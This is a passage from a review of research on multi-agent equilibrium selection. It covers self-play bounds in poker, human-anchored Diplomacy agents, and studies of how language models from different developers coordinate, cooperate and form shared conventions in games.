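Their first condition is that the game must nearly split into two-player games. In a *constant-sum polymatrix game*, each player plays a separate game with every other player, and the two payoffs in each game always add up to a fixed total. A player must use the same strategy in all of its games, and its overall payoff is the sum of its payoffs in them. The game with A, B and C is an exact example, because A's loss to B doesn't depend on what C does. In these games, the players' separate strategies still form an equilibrium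 after the coordination between them is removed.

That example also shows why the first condition isn't enough. Its equilibrium depends on the threat that B and C pose to each other. In the game between A and B alone, B would gain 1 by attacking. So MacQueen and Wright add a second condition, *subgame stability*, which requires that whenever the players are near an equilibrium of the whole game, every pair is also near an equilibrium of its own two-player game.

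Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between any real payoff and the corresponding payoff in the polymatrix approximation. Let $\gamma$ be the most that anyone could gain in a single pairwise game by changing strategy there. With $n$ players, new opponents can push a player's payoff below what its strategy would earn with the other strategies from training by at most

$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

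In each pairwise game, the opponent can gain at most $\gamma$ by changing strategy, so the player can lose at most $\gamma$ there. The player is in at most $n-1$ such games. The opponents can't do more damage by coordinating, because the loss each one causes doesn't depend on what the others do. The final $2\delta$ covers the approximation error, which can affect both the original payoff and the lower one. For A, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is 2, which equals the amount A stands to lose.

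Texas hold'em is too large for this calculation, so MacQueen and Wright examined three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They ran training 900 times from different starting points and divided the resulting strategies into 30 sets. Near these strategies, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, giving a bound of about 0.026 on the loss. On average, the bound was about two and a half times the largest loss they found when they mixed strategies from different runs.

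This supports their conjecture that skilled players of Texas hold'em, human or machine, stay in a part of the game that is close to a stable set of pairwise contests. But the evidence comes from a tiny version of poker and opponents trained by one algorithm, so it gives no guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

Another small card game shows why it matters how people actually play. One of three players gets a bad card and the other two get good ones. A player who stays in with the bad card wins only if both others fold. The effect of one player's fold therefore depends on whether the other folds too, so the game can't be split into pairs. But players with good cards have no reason to fold, and once MacQueen and Wright removed those folds, the game split into pairs exactly.

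The same reasoning suggests why Diplomacy is harder. An Austrian army holding a supply centre loses it if France attacks with Italy's support. If France attacks without support, or Italy supports an attack that France doesn't make, Austria loses nothing. Austria's loss therefore can't be the sum of one loss caused by France and another caused by Italy, because each would have to be zero, and so would their total. Supported attacks, unlike folding a good card, are essential to good play, so the problem remains even among skilled players.

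MacQueen and Wright also tested a game where they expected self-play to fail. Their version of Tiny Hanabi is Lewis's two-signal game with a second receiver, and every player gets 1 only if both receivers are right. Over 30 training runs, some groups learned one code and some learned the other. When players from different runs were combined, the payoff in the worst case fell by about 1, the whole amount at stake.

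The calculation gave a $\delta$ of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of almost 0, so the bound was also about 1. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the closest approximation the algorithm found was a game in which everyone gets 0.5 whatever they do. That trivial approximation would give a bound of 1 for any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The result therefore shows that the method correctly gives no guarantee for Tiny Hanabi, but not that self-play will fail in every game with a high $\delta$.

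### Training that stays close to human play

If self-play can reach many equilibria, an agent that will play with people needs to reach one that people use. Starting from human games isn't enough. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how well agents predicted the moves in about 630 human games held out from training. DORA and an agent that began from human play both moved further from human choices as self-play continued.

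The researchers therefore made human play part of the goal throughout training. They trained a network to imitate people and used its strategy, $\tau$, as an *anchor*. When an agent chooses a strategy $x$, its score is

$$u(x, y) - \lambda D(x \,\|\, \tau),$$

where $y$ stands for the other players' strategies. The penalty $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $x$ equals $\tau$ and grows as they differ. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. After enough rounds of the search, the agent chooses an option $a$ with a probability proportional to

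$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the option's average payoff.

Suppose people attack from the west 90% of the time and from the east 10% of the time, and both attacks are equally good. An agent trained from scratch could settle on either. The anchored agent keeps the human frequencies, so its orders will usually match a human ally's. If the eastern attack is better by 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the agent still attacks from the west about 77% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, it nearly always attacks from the east. The agent can therefore follow human habits when options have similar value without copying people's serious mistakes.

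People vary in how well they play, so the method uses a range of values for $\lambda$. During its search, the agent assumes each player might stick closely to the anchor or depart from it to gain more. It uses a low $\lambda$ for its own orders, so it plays more strongly itself while still predicting human-like play from others.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two programs this way, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, named for the values of $\lambda$ used in training. They tested both, along with two other programs, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. One of the other programs, BRBot, had learned the best response to the model that imitated human play.

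| Program | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating system that adjusts for the opponents' strength and the starting country. The averages have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people or, on this evidence alone, clearly better than BRBot. Its advantage over DORA is much larger. In a separate test with a mixed population of programs, the two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

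DORA's 13% was only slightly below an equal share. It did better among six people than either DORA run did among six copies of the other run, although the tournament used a retrained version and shorter games. Six people with different habits may have been less able to act together than six identical programs. A newcomer's score in Diplomacy seems to depend on how well the other players work with each other, as well as on how well the newcomer works with them.

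### Language models at the board

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied the same anchoring idea to a language model in *DipLLM*. They had DipNet play games, used a search anchored to DipNet's human-like strategy to evaluate possible orders, and trained the language model on the results. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, so it doesn't have to compare whole sets of orders. They report that it beat Cicero, an earlier program that can negotiate in words, at no-press Diplomacy with only 1.5% of Cicero's training data.

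The DipLLM paper proves that its training goal leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and argues that such results often carry over to games with more players, citing the DORA paper among others. DORA does show that the search method can produce strong play among seven players, but its failures with other agents show that the two-player guarantee doesn't carry over. The human anchor is a better reason to expect DipLLM to fit in with people.

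*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes the board in text so that language models without special training for the game can play it in full, including negotiation. Larger models did best, but a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and smaller models played adequately. Negotiation lets players agree on who will move and who will support, which the no-press programs had to infer from earlier turns. It also lets them lie, since promises in Diplomacy aren't binding.

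*SPIN-Bench* (2025) divides the powers among two to five language-model agents. If two agents control all the powers and each cares only about its own side's total, the game is again two-player and zero-sum. Each agent then writes both the move and the support for its side, so the orders can match without a convention. With a third agent, two can again combine against one. Varying the number of agents could repeat the comparison from the DORA experiments while keeping the starting position the same.

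## Language models from different developers

DORA's two training runs started from random networks, so they had no conventions in common. Language models from different developers start with more in common, because they learn from much of the same human text. If that text contains conventions for choosing among equilibria, two models that have never played together might both follow them. Few studies test this directly by pairing models from different developers in games with several good equilibria. Most pair each model with copies of itself, or measure something other than the choice among equilibria.

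### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The preprint *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. It covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released newer ones since. In most trials, the players repeat one game for ten rounds, and both can see the full record of play.

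The coordination games are the most relevant to the choice among equilibria. A model's coordination rate is the share of rounds in which its choice matched the other player's, and it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The rate covers six games: two versions of the couple's choice between evenings out, two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player tries not to match. If players match in half the rounds of matching pennies and all six games count equally, a model that always matched in the other five would score about 0.92, and one that guessed between two options would score 0.50. The models' scores are similar, but the lowest are closer to guessing than to perfect coordination.

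Similar averages also don't show that the models are compatible. British drivers avoid one another as reliably as French drivers do, but a British driver and a French driver would collide if each kept to their usual side of the road. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another in every combination. Affonso gives pair-by-pair results only for the prisoner's dilemma, so it is unclear whether mismatches were more common between models from different developers. The raw data are public, so other researchers could check. The other nine models, including the most capable, played only against fixed strategies such as "always choose A". A model can learn to match a fixed strategy by observing it for a round or two, without sharing any convention.

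Competitive play was also similar across models, with scores between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index based on auctions and other contests. Affonso expects models from different developers to be interchangeable in zero-sum games. They may well be, but a zero-sum player needs to be hard to exploit, whether or not it resembles other players. Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo, but Affonso did not do this with the language models.

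### What the cooperation rates measure

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are averages over ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this spread can't come from models choosing different equilibria, because the prompt states the number of rounds. In any equilibrium, both players defect (confess, in the suspects' version) in the last round, as they would in a single game. Neither can then reward or punish the other for what happened in round 9, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

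Since every equilibrium leads to the same play, the cooperation rate must depend on something else, such as how willing a model is to cooperate or what it expects from its partner. Expectations matter because defecting throughout is often a poor reply. In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One of the fixed strategies, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, a model earns 14 points over ten rounds by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by defecting only in the last round. The equilibrium strategy of always defecting guarantees at least 10 points but gives up more than half of the 32 available against tit-for-tat.

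The models handled the final round very differently:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch is consistent with a good reply to tit-for-tat. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that the model may just not reason backwards from the last round.

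At least one of the ten games has incompatible equilibria. Each player takes up to 50 units from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, this is close to the demand game. It is an equilibrium for the first player to take 40 and the second 30, and also for the first to take 30 and the second 40. The overall cooperation rate doesn't distinguish a failure to agree on shares from an unwillingness to cooperate.

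The models also faced different opponents, which exaggerates some of the differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, and its opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played other models, and its opponent had cooperated 50% of the time. After an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%. Both rarely cooperated after a defection. If Opus had responded the same way but faced as much defection as Haiku did, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first, instead of 68%. Haiku cooperated in 37% of those rounds, so the gap shrinks from about 31 points to 12. This adjustment may be too large, because an opponent like tit-for-tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates first.

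Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does. Even so, the developer's name would be a poor guide for a partner, since OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5% and 53.7% of the time and Google's between 8.3% and 56.8%. Cooperation also changed between successive versions, rising from 23.0% in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4 and falling from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent that had learned what to expect from one version could therefore be wrong about the next.

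### Copies and mixed pairs

Repeated play lets models adjust to each other, so one-shot games are a stricter test of shared conventions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a preprint, two copies of the same model each choose an action once, without communicating, after being told that the other player is a copy. When success meant choosing the same action, most models scored above the Nash equilibrium prediction, and adding more actions didn't clearly hurt them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored below the prediction when the copies had to choose different actions, and also in the couple's game. Larger models were no more likely to succeed.

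Emmons and colleagues' two taxis face this difficulty. Copies that reason alike tend to choose alike, which is ideal when they need to pull the same lever but bad when they need to serve different passengers. A model's success with its copy therefore isn't evidence that it follows a convention shared by other developers' models. In games for larger teams, even copies coordinated much less reliably.

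*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), also a preprint, paired four models, one with 8 billion parameters and three larger, in four matrix games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with one another, but every pair that included the small model ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner responded by defecting too. In the couple's game, pairs with the small model failed to take turns between the two evenings out, even though the larger model was able to.

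### Focal points for models and people

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions, 14 first used in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. Two players succeed if they pick the same answer. The main comparison uses seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, with the options in several random orders. The preprint also includes smaller tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

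The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. When trying to coordinate, the seven models together did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Some of the Nottingham questions show why:

| Options | People's usual choice when predicting or matching a partner | Models' tendency |
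|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

Choosing the first option is a reasonable way to match a partner who sees the same list. When each player sees the options in a different order, it works no better than choosing at random, because "first" is then a label the players don't share, like "lever 4". More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and still picked the first option.

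Models from the same family coordinated better than the mixed group. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people. Shared training text evidently gives models some common focal points, but models from the same family have more of them in common.

Changing the prompt can make models agree on an answer that most people don't choose. When the researchers told the models to choose the most distinctive option, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 2.86 when coordinating, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had mostly chosen Florida. A person and a model would therefore usually choose different places, even though each group could coordinate internally.

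The researchers also pooled people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. Without special prompting, the Nottingham coordination score fell by 0.87, from about 2.18 to 1.31. If half the pooled answers came from the model, then a quarter of the possible pairs are two people, a quarter are two runs of the model, and half are one of each. Two runs of the model match at least as often as chance, so they score at least 1. The score $s$ for a person paired with the model then satisfies

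$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2.18) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}s \le 1.31,$$

which means that $s$ is at most about 1.03. On average, a person and the model would match hardly more often than two players choosing at random.

Telling the models to answer as someone from Nottingham made them choose Saturday night almost every time, and the loss from mixing people with GPT-oss-120B fell from 0.87 to 0.49. But the instruction specifies whose conventions to follow, and a model meeting a stranger may not know that. The instruction can also mislead a model. With this prompt and a high level of reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, while people tended to choose 2000.

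### Conventions that form through repeated play

Models that don't share a convention at first may develop one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a *naming game*. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each name one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a population.

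Each population consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every population settled on a single letter, and all except those using Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters should be interchangeable, but agents settled on some much more often than others. This happened even when agents with no memory showed no preference. With only Q and M available, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M on its next turn 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history, but with Q and M swapped throughout, chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Other-play would rule out such a strategy, because relabelling the letters changes it.

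The bias could help strangers coordinate, since separate populations of the same model would tend to settle on the same letter. But different models favoured different letters, so their populations could adopt incompatible conventions.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding a *committed minority* of agents that always used the other letter. When the minority was large enough, everyone else switched. The share required ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 population, or about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. A convention based on the favoured letter took a larger minority to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

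A later preprint, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), found similar variation. Two models switched when 20% of agents were committed, five needed 30% or more, two never switched, and two never formed a convention. Several models agreed from the first interaction by choosing the first name in the list, a shortcut that Ashery and colleagues had prevented by shuffling the letters for each agent.

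These populations each contained only one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, mixed three models in each population. The models it tests are newer and include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. Each population had eight agents of each model, and every agent started with its memory filled with a meaningless label specific to its model. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, which held the last 20 labels. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

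In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a number $w$ for each model, which measures how strongly it favours the most common label in its memory. If $x_k$ is the share of the population's answers that use label $k$, and $w_k$ belongs to the model that started with that label, then in their account the share's growth rate is

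$$w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2.$$

For the three Gemma 4 models, from largest to smallest, $w$ is 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When each label has a third of the answers, the growth rates are about 0.13, 0.05 and −0.18, so the smallest model's label declines first. As one of the other labels becomes more common, its growth rate rises, so a small lead tends to widen. Chance still affects which label wins, but the largest model's label won 78% of the trials.

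Most of these mixtures used models from a single developer. In one exception, Gemma 4 31B from Google played with Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B from Alibaba. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, so the mixed populations reached agreement, with no clear leader. But each trial allowed up to 1,440 interactions, so two agents that must match at their first meeting can't rely on this process.

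*KoAGE* (2026), a preprint about Korean neologisms, mixed four models that could talk to one another. They produced 31 shared names in 32 sessions, about as well as the strongest models did in groups of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 13 of the names and Gemini 3 Flash 12. But a session counted as a success if at least two agents gave the same name at the end, a much weaker standard than agreement by the whole group.

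### Mixed pairs with hidden information

Tasks with hidden information would test shared conventions more severely, but few studies pair models from different developers on them. In one such study, Ramesh and colleagues tested Hanabi teams that combined xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini. These teams avoided the collapse in scores that self-play agents suffer when paired with unfamiliar partners.

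*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a preprint, tested 32 models on solving mazes in pairs. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives the prompt for a game of this kind. Each model receives a map of the same maze with some cells hidden, and the two maps together show enough to solve it. The models discuss each step and then move together, and one wrong move loses the game.

Unlike Lewis's sender and receiver, these players already share a code, because they can describe their maps in ordinary language. But models that solved mazes well on their own did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Copies have the same habits, so a clash between developers' conventions can't explain this drop. The copies may have trouble exchanging information or keeping track of what the other knows. When the two models differed, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. A weaker model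 did much better when it took over after a stronger one had handled the first steps.

Designers can also supply a convention in writing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models in separate runs write programs that must later cooperate. The runs don't communicate, but each has a critic that checks its programs against the same document, which serves as the convention. The instructions require this document to be specific enough for independent critics to approve compatible programs. It is therefore more specific than the high-level ideas that Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share.
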